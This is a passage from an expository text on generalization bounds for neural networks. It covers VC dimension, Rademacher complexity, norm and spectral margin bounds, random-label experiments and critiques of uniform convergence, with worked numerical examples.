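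The simplest networks to analyze are made of threshold units, each of which outputs one of two values depending on which side of a flat boundary its input lies on. Zhao bounds the growth function of such a network by multiplying the bounds for its units. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a unit with q parameters can produce at most (en)^q labelings of n inputs, so a network with W parameters in total can produce at most (en)^W. To shatter n inputs, the network must produce all 2^n labelings. This requires 2^n ≤ (en)^W, which is possible only if n is at most of order W log W.

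Most deep networks instead use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proves that the VC dimension of a ReLU network with W weights and L layers is at most of order W·L·log W. It also proves that for nearly every combination of W and L, some ReLU network has a VC dimension of at least order W·L·log(W/L). The upper bound holds for every ReLU network, but a particular network's VC dimension may be well below the lower bound.

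The upper bound again comes from counting. For a fixed sample, the network's output on each input is a polynomial in the weights as long as changing the weights doesn't switch any unit between zero and positive on any of the inputs. Bartlett and colleagues divide the space of possible weights, layer by layer, into regions where no unit switches. An older result by Hugh Warren limits how many sign patterns a set of polynomials can produce within each region. Multiplying that limit by the number of regions bounds the growth function.

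The lower bound comes from a network built to store labels in the binary digits of its weights. One part of the input selects a weight, and the other selects a digit. The first layer picks out the weight, and later layers extract its digits a few at a time until they reach the selected one. With more layers, the network can read longer numbers, which is why depth increases the VC dimension of ReLU networks but has no such effect in networks of threshold units.

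The same counting method works for transformers, the networks behind today's language models. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) analyzes a simplified version in which each attention step selects positions in the text instead of blending them. Once these selections and the states of the ReLUs are fixed, the output is again a polynomial in the weights. The bound depends on the length of the text as well as on depth and the number of weights.

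### An image network with 25 million weights

ResNet-50, a widely used image network, has 50 layers and about 25 million weights. Developers usually train it on the 1.28 million labeled pictures in ImageNet. These come in a thousand categories, but the VC dimension applies to two-way labels, so suppose the task is only to sort the pictures into two groups.

For a network with W = 25 million weights and L = 50 layers, W·L·log₂ W is about 31 billion, ignoring the constant factor. The VC dimension of a real network this size can't be that high, because its weights have limited precision. Shattering d pictures takes at least 2^d different classifiers, and 25 million weights of 32 bits each can represent at most 2^800,000,000 classifiers, so d is at most 800 million.

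Even if d were only W, or 25 million, it would far exceed the 2.56 million pictures in the training and ghost samples together, so the Sauer–Shelah lemma wouldn't rule out any labelings. (The standard formula applies only when 2n is at least d, and with these numbers it gives the square root of a negative number.) With all 2^(2n) labelings possible, the bound on the gap is √(16 ln 2), or about 333 percentage points.

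To bring the bound below 100 points, the developer would need about 1.1 billion labeled pictures, over 850 times as many as ImageNet has. A bound of 10 points would take about 215 billion. The crude union bound over all 32-bit networks falls below 100 points with fewer pictures, about 280 million, because its constants are better.

This network's true VC dimension could be smaller than W, but probably not by enough to help. Large networks can fit training pictures with randomly assigned labels, which suggests that the class can shatter its own training set. If it can, d is at least n and the standard bound is at least 235 points. The course slides *Generalization Theory for Deep Learning* note that the VC dimension is the same for networks trained on true labels and on random ones. A bound based on it therefore can't distinguish a network that has learned to recognize cats from one that has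 memorized random labels.

The bound also follows the wrong trend as networks grow. Valle-Pérez and Louis observe that the VC dimension rises with the number of parameters, while the measured error of large networks tends to stay level or fall. No bound that depends only on the hypothesis class and n can improve on the VC bound by more than a constant factor, so they conclude that no bound of this kind can explain why large networks generalize.

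### Does VC theory explain double descent after all?

Lee and Cherkassky (2022), in *VC Theoretical Explanation of Double Descent*, reject this conclusion. In *double descent*, the test error first falls as a model grows, then rises as the model becomes just large enough to fit all the training data, and then falls again as the model grows further. Lee and Cherkassky argue that the second fall is consistent with VC theory, despite appearances, because the VC dimension, properly estimated, also falls.

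Part of their case concerns the formula. For a classifier with no training errors, VC theory also provides a bound that shrinks in proportion to d/n instead of √(d/n), apart from logarithms:

true error ≤ (a₁/n) · ( d (ln(a₂n/d) + 1) + ln(4/δ) )

In the worst case, a₁ = 4 and a₂ = 2. With d = 10 and n = 100,000, this gives 0.45%, compared with 9.5 points from the standard form. They are right that critics often overlook this version, but it still gives no useful bound for the image network. With d = 25 million, it takes about 460 million pictures to bring the bound below 100%.

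Lee and Cherkassky also overstate the improvement. They say that when d/n = 0.1, the faster bound gives about 10% and the slower one about 33%, but these figures leave out the constants and the logarithm. Even with the smaller constants they recommend (a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 1), their formula gives 99%.

Their result depends mostly on how they estimate d. They study a model that turns each picture into N fixed random features and then trains a linear classifier on these. They estimate d as one plus the smaller of N and the squared norm of the trained weights (the sum of their squares). This estimate rises with N when N is small, but falls when N is large, because training finds solutions with smaller weights as N grows.

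They tested this on pictures of handwritten fives and eights, using 800 for training and 2,000 for testing. The resulting curves fell, rose and fell again, as the measured error did. Results were similar on several other datasets. They then trained networks with one layer of hidden units, using only the squared norm of the output weights as the dimension. With 2,000 hidden units, this dimension was 2.3 and the test error was 3.1%. Putting 2.3 into their simplified formula gives 5.9%.

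This match is unusually close for a VC formula, and it doesn't depend much on the smaller constants. With the worst-case constants and their 14% failure probability, the result would still be about 10%. Its validity depends on whether 2.3 is a legitimate value for d.

Under the ordinary definition, limiting the norm of a linear classifier's weights does not reduce its VC dimension. Halving all the weights and the bias halves the classifier's output but changes none of its labels. Linear classifiers with small weights can therefore shatter as many points as those with large weights, and with 2,000 features their VC dimension is 2,001. The norm matters only if the classifier must also separate the two classes by a minimum margin. Lee and Cherkassky acknowledge that their quantity is better known as a "scale-sensitive" dimension, which includes such a margin.

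That quantity also requires all the training data to lie within a sphere of radius 1. They rescale each feature to lie between −1 and 1, but a point with 2,000 such features can still be almost 45 units from the center.

The hidden-unit networks raise another problem because training adjusts the features as well as the output weights. Lee and Cherkassky hypothesize that their estimate holds for these networks when the networks are wide and the data are cleanly separable. They support this with theoretical work suggesting that very wide networks behave almost like linear classifiers.

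Their claim that the dimension can depend on the training algorithm is better supported. If training never returns networks with large weights, the class of networks it can return is smaller than the class of all networks with that architecture. But the class has to include every network that training would return on other data, and ordinary training also fits random labels. A developer could use the small norm she observed only if she had fixed a limit on the weights in advance, or had fixed a series of limits and divided δ among them.

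Their results therefore make a good case that the size of the weights, more than their number, governs the error in these small experiments, but they are weaker evidence for a guaranteed limit on that error. By Nagarajan's standard, under which a bound should follow the right trends, this counts in their favor. But they chose the constants partly by how well the curves fitted. With a₁ = a₂ = 1, the fit was better on clean data, but the calculated "bound" fell below the measured error when they corrupted 5% of the labels. The largest-scale test of the idea for a deep network used LeNet-5, a small image network from the 1990s, again on handwritten digits.

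## Does Rademacher complexity give tighter bounds for deep networks?

Unlike the VC dimension, Rademacher complexity depends on the training pictures and can distinguish a classifier that is barely right from one that is right by a wide margin. It can make this distinction because it applies to numerical outputs as well as labels.

### Matching coin flips

Toss a fair coin for each of the n training inputs, and write σᵢ = +1 for heads and σᵢ = −1 for tails. The *empirical Rademacher complexity* of a class F on these inputs is

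Rad(F) = E[ max over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ],

where E is the mean over the coin tosses. (If no member of the class attains the maximum, the definition uses the least upper bound.)

For a classifier that outputs +1 or −1, each coin toss it matches adds 1/n to the sum, and each one it misses subtracts 1/n. The complexity is therefore 1 − 2e, where e is the lowest error rate the class can reach on the coin-toss labels, averaged over the tosses. If the best classifier gets 45% of the labels wrong on average, the complexity is 0.1.

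A class with one member has a complexity of 0, because a fixed classifier matches half the coins on average. A class that can produce every labeling of the inputs always matches every coin, so its complexity is 1. On the points 1, 2 and 3, the intervals of the previous section can produce seven of the eight labelings, which score 1 each. On the eighth they can match two points out of three, which scores 1/3. Their complexity is therefore (7 + 1/3)/8, or about 0.92.

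Suppose each predictor outputs a weighted sum w·x, where the weight vector w has length (norm) at most B and every input x has length at most R. The lecture notes *Generalization* bound the complexity of this class in three steps.

1. The sum in the definition equals w·v, where v = (1/n) Σ σᵢxᵢ. Its largest value is B times the length of v.
2. Multiplying out the squared length of v gives terms σᵢσⱼ(xᵢ·xⱼ). Those with i ≠ j average to zero, because the coins are independent. The rest add up to at most R²/n.
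3. The mean length is at most the square root of the mean squared length, so Rad(F) ≤ BR/√n.

The number of coordinates never enters this calculation.

### The bound and its proof

Bartlett and Mendelson published the standard theorem in 2002. For classifiers that output +1 or −1, it gives

true error ≤ training error + Rad(F) + 3√( ln(2/δ) / 2n ), with probability at least 1 − δ,

for every classifier in F at once. Many writers put a 2 in front of the complexity because they apply the definition to the losses, and the complexity of right-or-wrong losses is half that of the classifiers. With the developer's 50,000 training pictures and δ = 0.05, the last term is 1.8 percentage points.

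The proof concerns the largest gap between true and training error anywhere in the class.

1. *Bounded differences.* Replacing one training example changes each classifier's training error by at most 1/n, so it changes the largest gap by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality, which generalizes Hoeffding's, says that such a quantity exceeds its mean by more than √(ln(1/δ)/2n) with probability at most δ.
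2. *Symmetrization.* To bound the mean, compare the training sample with a ghost sample, as in the VC proof, and pair up their examples. Swapping the two examples in a pair reverses the sign of that pair's contribution to the difference in error. The swap leaves all probabilities unchanged, because both examples come from the same distribution. A coin toss can therefore decide each swap, which puts a σᵢ in front of each pair. Splitting the pairs again shows that the mean largest gap is at most twice the average complexity of the losses.

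This leaves an average over all possible samples, but the developer has only one sample. Replacing one example also changes the complexity of the losses by at most 1/n, so she can apply McDiarmid's inequality again to replace the average with the value for her own sample. The first use adds one margin to the bound and the second adds two, giving the 3 in the formula.

### Massart's lemma and the VC bound

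Massart's lemma connects this complexity to the counting arguments behind the VC bound. If a class can produce only N labelings of the sample, then

Rad(F) ≤ √( 2 ln N / n ).

The proof resembles that of Hoeffding's inequality. For any λ > 0, the exponential of λ times the largest sum is at most the total of the exponentials for all N labelings. Each of these exponentials has mean at most e^(λ²n/2). Taking logarithms and choosing the λ that minimizes the bound gives the result.

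Intervals produce 5,051 labelings of 100 points, so their complexity there is at most 0.41. More generally, the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits N for a class of VC dimension d, which gives Rad(F) ≤ √(2d ln(en/d)/n). With d = 10 and n = 100,000, this is 4.5 points, and the full bound on the gap comes to 5.8 points, compared with 9.5 for the standard VC bound. Because the limit on Rad(F) holds for every sample, the second use of McDiarmid's inequality can be dropped, which lowers the total to 4.9 points, the same as Mohri's bound.

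So the Rademacher bound recovers a bound of the VC type, with better constants, even when the developer knows only d.

### A million dimensions

The improvement can be much larger when the weights are small. Flat boundaries in a space with a million coordinates have a VC dimension of 1,000,001. With n = 100,000, the VC bound on the gap is 333 points, the largest it can be. Limiting the length of the weights alone doesn't lower this bound.

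The limit does help if the developer also asks for a margin. Let the label y be +1 or −1, so that the margin y(w·x) is positive when the classifier is right. The *ramp loss* at level γ is 1 for margins of zero or less and falls in a straight line to 0 at a margin of γ. It is never smaller than the right-or-wrong loss, so a ceiling on the average ramp loss is also a ceiling on the true error. According to the contraction lemma, passing outputs through a function whose slope is at most 1/γ multiplies the complexity by at most 1/γ. Combining these results gives

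true error ≤ average ramp loss on the training set + 2BR/(γ√n) + 3√( ln(2/δ) / 2n ).

With R = 1, B = 10, γ = 1, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the middle term is 6.3 percentage points and the last is 1.3. If every training example has a margin of at least 1, the true error is therefore at most 7.6%, regardless of the number of coordinates.

Not every dataset allows this. By the calculation used for linear predictors, the class can produce every labeling with margin γ on at most (BR/γ)² inputs, which is 100 here. Fitting random labels with a margin of 1 on 100,000 orthogonal inputs would require weights of length 316, and the bound would exceed 200 points. The limit (BR/γ)² is also the scale-sensitive dimension that Lee and Cherkassky meant, and its conditions are met here.

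### Networks that fit random labels

The definition of Rademacher complexity suggests testing how well a network can fit its training data after the labels are replaced with random ones. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues did this with several image networks in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). Their main dataset was CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures in ten categories. For the random labels, they kept the settings they had used for the true ones.

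| Network | Parameters | Test error after training on true labels | Training error on random labels | Test error after training on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 14.25% | 0% | 90.22% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 23.93% | 0.18% | 90.14% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 47.61% | 0% | 89.52% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 49.49% | 0.66% | 89.39% |

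*(Without weight decay or data augmentation. Training error on the true labels was 0% for all four.)*

Random labels slowed training by only a small constant factor. The networks still fit the data when Zhang and colleagues replaced the pictures with random noise. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million pictures in a thousand categories, the larger Inception V3 network reached a training error of 4.8% on random labels without retuning.

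They also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n inputs with d coordinates each. For CIFAR-10 that is about 103,000 weights, far fewer than any network in the table has.

The consequence for the bound takes one line:

lowest error on random labels ≈ 0, so Rad(F) ≈ 1 − 2 × 0 = 1, and the ceiling on the true error is at least 100%.

The experiments used ten categories and the formula assumes two, but a network that can fit any labeling with ten categories can also fit one that uses only two of them.

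The same conclusion follows without the formula, because Rademacher complexity, like the VC dimension, doesn't depend on the labels. The bound therefore allows the same gap whether the labels are true or random. After training on random labels, the small Inception network's gap was about 90 points. A valid bound must allow a gap that large, so it must also allow one after training on the true labels, when the actual gap was only about 14 points.

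*Regularization*, which discourages complicated solutions during training, usually didn't prevent networks from fitting random labels. With dropout and weight decay, which penalizes large weights, Inception V3 still fitted 91% of the random ImageNet labels. The one exception was the small AlexNet, which failed to fit random labels when trained with weight decay. But on true labels weight decay lowered its test error only from 23.9% to 22.6%, so weight decay can hardly be the main reason that it generalizes.

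### Can anyone measure a low complexity?

*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) points out that calculating Rademacher complexity exactly would require finding the best network for each of the 2^n possible sets of coin tosses. By McDiarmid's inequality, however, a single set of 50,000 tosses gives a value within about 1.2 points of the mean with 95% confidence, so the number of sets isn't the real obstacle.

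The harder part is finding the network in the class that best matches those tosses. The match achieved by a trained network is only a lower bound on the best possible match. An experiment can therefore show that the complexity is high, but a failure to fit random labels doesn't show that it is low. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes exact computation as infeasible for modern networks and develops an empirical substitute. The substitute is useful for studying memorization but doesn't provide a guarantee.

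The same difficulty affects a more hopeful result in *Generalization by Recognizing Confusion* (2020), which studies self-adaptive training, a method that doesn't fit random labels. The measured match with random labels fell toward zero as the training set grew, which the paper takes as a sign that the method's complexity is low. A bound would require showing that no network the method could return, for any labels on these pictures, matches the random labels well. The experiment tested only the network trained on those random labels.

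### Limiting the weights, layer by layer

The usual response to the random-label problem is to bound the complexity of a smaller class, such as networks whose weights are below some limit, and to require a margin. This extends the bound for linear models to networks with several layers.

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015) used the *path norm*. For each path from an input to the output, multiply the absolute values of the weights along it, then add up the results for all paths. For ReLU networks with D inputs, L layers and a path norm of at most φ, the complexity is at most

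2^L · φ · √( ln(2D) / n ) · (largest absolute value of any input).

Dziugaite and Roy (2017) tested this in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* on a network with 600 hidden units and two layers of weights. The network was trained to sort handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset into two groups. For 55,000 training images of 784 pixels each, with pixel brightness between 0 and 1, the complexity term is about 0.093φ/γ, where φ is the path norm and γ is the margin. This term stays below 100 percentage points only if the path norm is less than about 11 times the margin.

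The usual random starting weights already gave a vacuous bound, so Dziugaite and Roy made them 400 times smaller. They also chose the best margin after seeing the data without correcting the bound for that choice, which makes it look tighter than it should. The bound still became vacuous within a fraction of the first pass through the data, before the training error had fallen much below chance. Penalizing the path norm brought the bound below 100% only when the penalty was so strong that the training error stayed at roughly 20% or 30%, and even then the bound was above 50%, the error rate of guessing.

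Other bounds in this family limit the weights of each layer separately. The *Frobenius norm* of a layer is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. If this norm is at most B in each of L layers, the Rademacher complexity is at most (2B)^L · R/√n. The proof in *Generalization* removes one layer at a time. Each layer adds a factor of at most B from its weight matrix and a factor of 2 from an absolute value in the argument. The ReLUs add no further factor because their slope is at most 1.

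Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2018) replaced the factor 2^L with one that grows only as √L. For a network with 50 layers, this reduces the factor from about 10^15 to about 10. The bound still contains the product of the layers' norms, which can be as large as the factor that was replaced. For example, a layer that passes on 1,024 numbers unchanged has a Frobenius norm of 32, so ten such layers multiply the bound by 32^10, or about 10^15, even though they don't change the network's output.

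### The spectral-norm bound

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, avoided this particular waste by using the *spectral norm* of each layer, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. For a layer that changes nothing, the spectral norm is 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network and every margin γ > 0 satisfy

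true error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + Õ( |X| · C · ln H / (γn) + √( ln(1/δ) / n ) ),

where

C = ( ∏ ρᵢsᵢ ) × ( Σ (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3) )^(3/2).

The product and the sum run over the layers, and Õ hides constants and logarithms. The other symbols are as follows.

- γ is the margin. With several categories, the margin of an example is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other.
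- |X| is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of the training inputs. If every input has length R, it equals R√n, and the first term becomes RC/(γ√n), apart from the logarithm. This is the linear bound with C in place of B.
- sᵢ is the spectral norm of layer i, and ρᵢ is the steepest slope of its nonlinear function, which is 1 for ReLUs. Their product limits how far the output can move when the input moves by one unit.
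- bᵢ measures how far the layer's weights are from a reference matrix fixed in advance, such as zero. It adds up, over the units in the layer, the length of the difference in each unit's incoming weights.
- H is the width of the widest layer. Like other measures of size, it enters explicitly only through a logarithm.

The proof replaces each layer's matrix with the nearest one in a finite set. This causes a small error, which each later layer can multiply by at most its spectral norm, so the bound contains a product of spectral norms. The replacement leaves a finite number of networks, and Dudley's entropy integral, a refinement of Massart's lemma, converts that number into a bound on the Rademacher complexity.

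Nagarajan explains that a bound with the margin in its denominator would be invalid without the norms in its numerator. Multiplying the last layer's weights by a thousand would make every margin a thousand times larger, and so lower the bound, without changing any prediction. In the spectral bound, C grows by the same factor, so the ratio of C to the margin stays the same.

The bound can still be very loose in a favorable case. Suppose a network has ten layers of 1,024 units that each rotate their input without stretching it, and we use zero as the reference. The product is 1, but bᵢ is 1,024 for every layer, so the second factor in C is about 32,000. With 50,000 pictures and a margin equal to the inputs' length, the complexity term is about 14,500 percentage points, even ignoring the hidden constants and logarithms. It would take about a billion pictures to bring it down to 100. If the developer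 had guessed the rotations in advance and used them as references, the second factor would have been zero.

### What the spectral bound gets right

Bartlett and colleagues used their bound to compare margins across datasets, but didn't report a value for the bound itself. They divided each margin by C|X|/n. For an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10, the raw margins looked similar with true and random labels, but the scaled margins were clearly smaller with random labels. The scaled margins were larger for MNIST, an easier dataset. For CIFAR-100, which sorts similar pictures into a hundred categories, they were about as small as for CIFAR-10 with random labels.

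The comparison also held during training. The product of the spectral norms kept growing after the gap between training and test error had leveled off, but the normalized margins stabilized. Unlike Rademacher complexity for the whole class, the normalized margins distinguish a network that learned from one that memorized. By Nagarajan's standard, this is progress toward explaining generalization.

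A small weight norm alone is a less reliable guide to test error. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST with a model that is linear in its weights, first on the raw images and then after a standard image transform. The transform cut the test error from 1.2% to 0.6% but raised the norm of the weights from about 220 to 390. It also changed the lengths of the inputs, and the bounds depend on both input length and weight norm, so the result isn't a clean counterexample to the bounds. But it shows that comparing weights without comparing inputs can mislead.

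### Computed values

*Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) computes a related norm-based bound by Galanti and colleagues for two trained networks, at 99% confidence.

| Network and data | Measured test error | Norm-based ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.50% | 3.14 × 10^8 % |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 5.84% | 3.80 × 10^21 % |

Such bounds shrink roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of training images. Even if the norms stayed the same with more data, which may not be true (see the next section), the first network would need about ten trillion times as many training images to bring the bound on its error down to 100%.

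Bazinet and colleagues attribute the size of these figures to cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which keeps pushing the weights to grow. Multiplying across layers makes the figures much larger. If a bound overstates the effect of each layer by a factor of 10, it overstates the combined effect of 18 layers by a factor of 10^18.

Bartlett and colleagues show that the class of ReLU networks whose spectral norms have a product of at most r has a Rademacher complexity at least proportional to r. Any bound that covers this whole class and relies on its complexity therefore has to include the product. The second factor in C has no matching lower bound, so a better proof may be able to remove it.

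These enormous figures come from upper estimates of the Rademacher complexity, which people use because nobody can compute the real value. The complexity itself never exceeds 1 for classifiers that output +1 or −1, so with 50,000 examples the original theorem's bound on the gap never exceeds 102 percentage points. A developer could replace any estimate above 1 with 1, but the resulting bound would still be vacuous.

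### A Rademacher bound of 12%?

Truong (2022), in *On Rademacher Complexity-based Generalization Bounds for Deep Learning*, reports a bound well below 100% for a small convolutional network trained on 12,665 examples to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Truong estimates the network's complexity at 0.00504 and puts its true error at no more than 12.1% with 95% confidence. The measured test error was 0.095%.

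The network used sigmoid units, whose slope never exceeds 1/4. The bound multiplies the maximum slopes of three layers. With the same weights, ReLUs, whose maximum slope is 1, would therefore make the complexity term 64 times larger, raising it from about 8 points to more than 500. The term also grows with the number of categories, and this task had only two.

The bound appears to use the trained network's own weights as the limits that define the class, without accounting for the fact that they were chosen after training. Setting up a fine grid of limits in advance and dividing δ among them would fix this and raise the bound only slightly. Truong also treats the sigmoid's value at zero inconsistently. The lemma for ordinary layers adds a term of 0.0044 for it, but the main theorem multiplies that term by the complexity of the earlier layers, which makes it almost zero. Adding the term for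 the last layer alone would raise the bound to about 19%.

A third problem could be more serious. The formula for the second convolutional layer counts nine weights per filter, which is correct for a filter that reads a single channel. In a standard network of this shape, each filter would read all 32 channels from the first layer and have 288 weights. If Truong's network was built this way, the complexity could be up to about 32 times larger, and the bound would be vacuous.

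Even if the 12.1% bound is correct, it depends on an easy two-class task, few layers, gentle slopes and small weights. A test set gives a much tighter bound. MNIST has 2,115 test images of zeros and ones, so the measured error corresponds to two mistakes, and the exact test-set bound is 0.3%.

### Complexity adjusted for the optimizer

*Learning in the Right Directions* (Rana, Das et al., 2026) applies Rademacher complexity to the optimizer, the rule that changes the weights during training. At each step, the optimizer uses a small batch of examples to estimate which change in the weights would reduce the loss. The paper's "algorithmically adjusted" complexity measures how well the random errors in these estimates can line up with any update the optimizer could make. It is used to bound the sampling error in the chosen direction. With a limit on the curvature of the loss, this bound guarantees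 a minimum decrease in the average loss on new data after one step.

This theorem doesn't give an upper bound on the trained network's error rate, so it can't be vacuous or nonvacuous in the usual sense. Its guarantee for new data also requires a fresh batch at every step. When training draws batches from a fixed dataset, the theorem applies only to the average loss on that dataset and leaves the generalization gap unknown.

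They also prove that a whole training run converges, but they assume a known limit on the noise and a condition on the shape of the loss that prevents training from stalling far from the minimum. With those assumptions and fresh data, a developer could in principle infer an error rate below 100% from a low loss, but she can't readily verify the assumptions for a deep network.

### VC and Rademacher bounds compared

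A developer can calculate the VC bound from the design of her network before collecting any pictures. The Rademacher bound requires the training inputs and the solution to an optimization problem that is infeasible to solve for deep networks. Norm and margin bounds with explicit constants are easy to compute after training, since they require only the weights, the margins and the lengths of the inputs.

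| | VC bound | Rademacher bound | Norm and margin bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must know | The VC dimension and n | The training inputs, and the best match with random signs | The size of the weights and inputs, and the margins |
| What increases the bound | More possible labelings on the worst set of inputs | A better fit to random labels on the actual inputs | Larger weights relative to the margin |
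| Gap for linear classifiers: a million coordinates, n = 100,000, B = 10, R = γ = 1 | 333 points | At most 7.6 points, using the ramp loss | 7.6 points |
| Gap for a class that fits every labeling, n = 50,000 | 333 points | 102 points | No upper limit |
| Same value for true and random labels? | Yes | Yes | No |

Dziugaite and Roy note that the VC bound on MNIST is already vacuous for a network with 72 units in its first hidden layer. A norm bound could be informative for a much wider network if training produced small weights and large margins, but in their experiments the weights grew faster than the margins.

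## Could a better complexity measure rescue bounds of this kind?

A bound can be far too large and still depend on the quantity that governs generalization. If that quantity is the size of the weights, a sharper proof or a better norm might eventually make the bound smaller. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, gave two reasons to doubt this. They found that norm-based bounds can increase as the training set grows, and they constructed examples in which uniform convergence, the usual method of proof, fails with any norm.

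### Bounds that rise while the error falls

Nagarajan and Kolter trained five-layer ReLU networks, 1,024 units wide, on MNIST samples of different sizes. They updated the weights after every image and stopped once 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell in proportion to n^(−0.43), where n is the number of training images. The spectral-norm bound of the previous section and a closely related bound grew at least as fast as n^0.68. Using ten times as much data therefore cut the test error by a factor of about 2.7 but raised the bounds by a factor of at least 4.8.

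Both formulas divide by √n, but their numerators grew faster than √n, so these bounds grew with more data, whereas the VC bound shrinks. The product of the spectral norms rose roughly in proportion to n, and the distance between the trained weights and their random starting values rose at least as fast as n^0.4. Measuring the distance from some other fixed point wouldn't help, because two networks that started from the same weights but trained on different samples also ended up farther apart as n grew.

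The rise isn't universal, since the bounds behaved better when each update used a larger batch of images. The distance from the starting weights also grew when Nagarajan and Kolter trained with squared error, so the rise isn't just a side effect of the cross-entropy loss.

### The smallest class that training allows

One response is to shrink the hypothesis class further, by leaving out every network that training would never return on real photographs.

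Nagarajan and Kolter used this idea to define the smallest bound that any proof relying on two-sided uniform convergence can give. They discard a collection of training sets with total probability at most δ, chosen to make the bound as small as possible, and keep only the predictors that training returns on the remaining sets. The bound is the largest difference, in either direction, between the true error of any of these predictors and its error on any of the remaining training sets.

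They then described a linear classifier for which even this bound is close to 100%, although the true error is close to zero. Each label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has two parts:

- The *signal* is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. It alone determines the label.
- The *noise* consists of D independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 32/D. Its squared length is about 32, and it has nothing to do with the label.

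Training starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step, which sets the weights to the sum of y times the input over the training set. The signal weights become 2nu, and the noise weights become the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

Each example's score is its margin, y(w·x), to which the signal always contributes 2nu·2u = 4. The contribution of the noise depends on the example. Take n = 1,000 and D = 1,024,000:

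| Examples | Signal | Noise (standard deviation 1) | Typical score | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.003% |
| Training | 4 | 32 | 36 | None |
| Training, with the noise reversed | 4 | −32 | −28 | All |

The noise in a new example is almost at right angles to the noise weights, so it barely affects the classification. But a training example's own noise is one of the vectors summed to make those weights, and its dot product with itself is its squared length, 32. Reversing the sign of the noise while keeping the signal and label turns +32 into −32, which outweighs the signal, so the classifier gets every example in this altered dataset wrong.

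Gaussian noise is symmetric around zero, so the altered dataset, in which the noise is reversed, was exactly as likely as the original. Suppose δ = 0.05. The developer may discard 5% of training sets, and at most another 5% are reversed versions of those. She therefore keeps at least 90% of training sets along with their reversed versions. For nearly all of these, the classifier has a true error near 0 and an error of 100% on the reversed set, so the bound must be at least as large as the difference.

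She can't avoid this by discarding the bad datasets, because each classifier has a different one. The lookup tables built from Monday's and Tuesday's pictures caused the same difficulty, but they were poor classifiers, whereas every classifier that training typically returns here is excellent. A more refined description of the weights can't help, because the class already contains only what training returns.

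An ordinary norm bound does no better. The weights have length 6√n, the inputs have length about 5.7 and the training margins are about 36, so the complexity term in the margin bound for linear classifiers is about 190 percentage points, however large n is. Setting the noise weights to zero would give a classifier with few parameters and a useful bound, but that bound wouldn't apply to the classifier the developer trained.

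Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behavior in a trained network. They trained a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. As the number of training points n grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, the test error fell roughly as 1/√n. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified every point in this new dataset, which was again as likely to be drawn as the original. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has tiny distortions around the training points. Such distortions would hardly affect the true error but would ruin uniform convergence.

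### Ways around the example

The bound in this example is two-sided, but a guarantee of good performance needs only one side, as Bartlett and Long (2020) point out in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*. The developer has to rule out a classifier with low error on her sample but high true error. Every classifier in the example has a true error near zero, though it has a high error on some other sample. A one-sided bound for the same class would be tight, because the true error can't exceed any sample error by much.

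This objection is correct but so far of little practical help, because we can derive that one-sided bound only if we already know that the true errors are small. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their result doesn't cover purely one-sided bounds, but say that existing techniques control both sides. They also show that PAC-Bayes bounds, which are usually stated in one-sided form, are nearly vacuous in these examples. They don't rule out uniform convergence for networks trained with explicit regularization, such as weight decay.

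Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, keep the two-sided method but apply it to a different predictor. For any surrogate predictor Q, the average gap of the trained predictor h is the sum of three averages:

1. the true error of h minus the true error of Q;
2. the generalization gap of Q;
3. the training error of Q minus the training error of h.

Uniform convergence is needed only for the second term, so the aim is to find a Q that behaves like h but depends less on the details of the sample.

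The main example uses strings of 2d bits, which the correct rule labels by whether at most half the bits are ones. The learned classifier follows this rule everywhere except on the exact opposites of its training strings, which it gets wrong unless they were also in the training set. With n training strings, its true error is at most n/2^(2d), but the dataset of opposites is as likely as the original, so uniform convergence fails as before. The surrogate replaces the first k bits of each training string with random bits, drawn afresh for every prediction. Its mistakes then no longer fall exactly on the opposites, and its error on them drops to about 1 in 2^k. For 1,000 training strings of 100 bits, randomizing 20 bits is enough to reduce the bound on the average gap to about 1.4 percentage points.

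This explains why the classifier generalizes, and uniform convergence is part of the explanation. It would be hard to turn into a certificate for the cat classifier, because the developer would have to redraw part of each training photograph from the true distribution, which she doesn't know. The argument can also become circular. If the surrogate retains no information about the training set, the decomposition reduces to the statement that the gap equals itself.

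Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, instead restrict the comparison to predictors with zero training error. This removes the troublesome pairs, because a classifier that gets every example in a sample wrong no longer counts for that sample. They study linear regression, which predicts a number, with Gaussian inputs x and labels that contain random noise of variance σ². With high probability, every predictor that fits the training data exactly and has weights of length at most B satisfies

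mean squared error on new data ≤ (1 + a small term) · B² · E|x|² / n.

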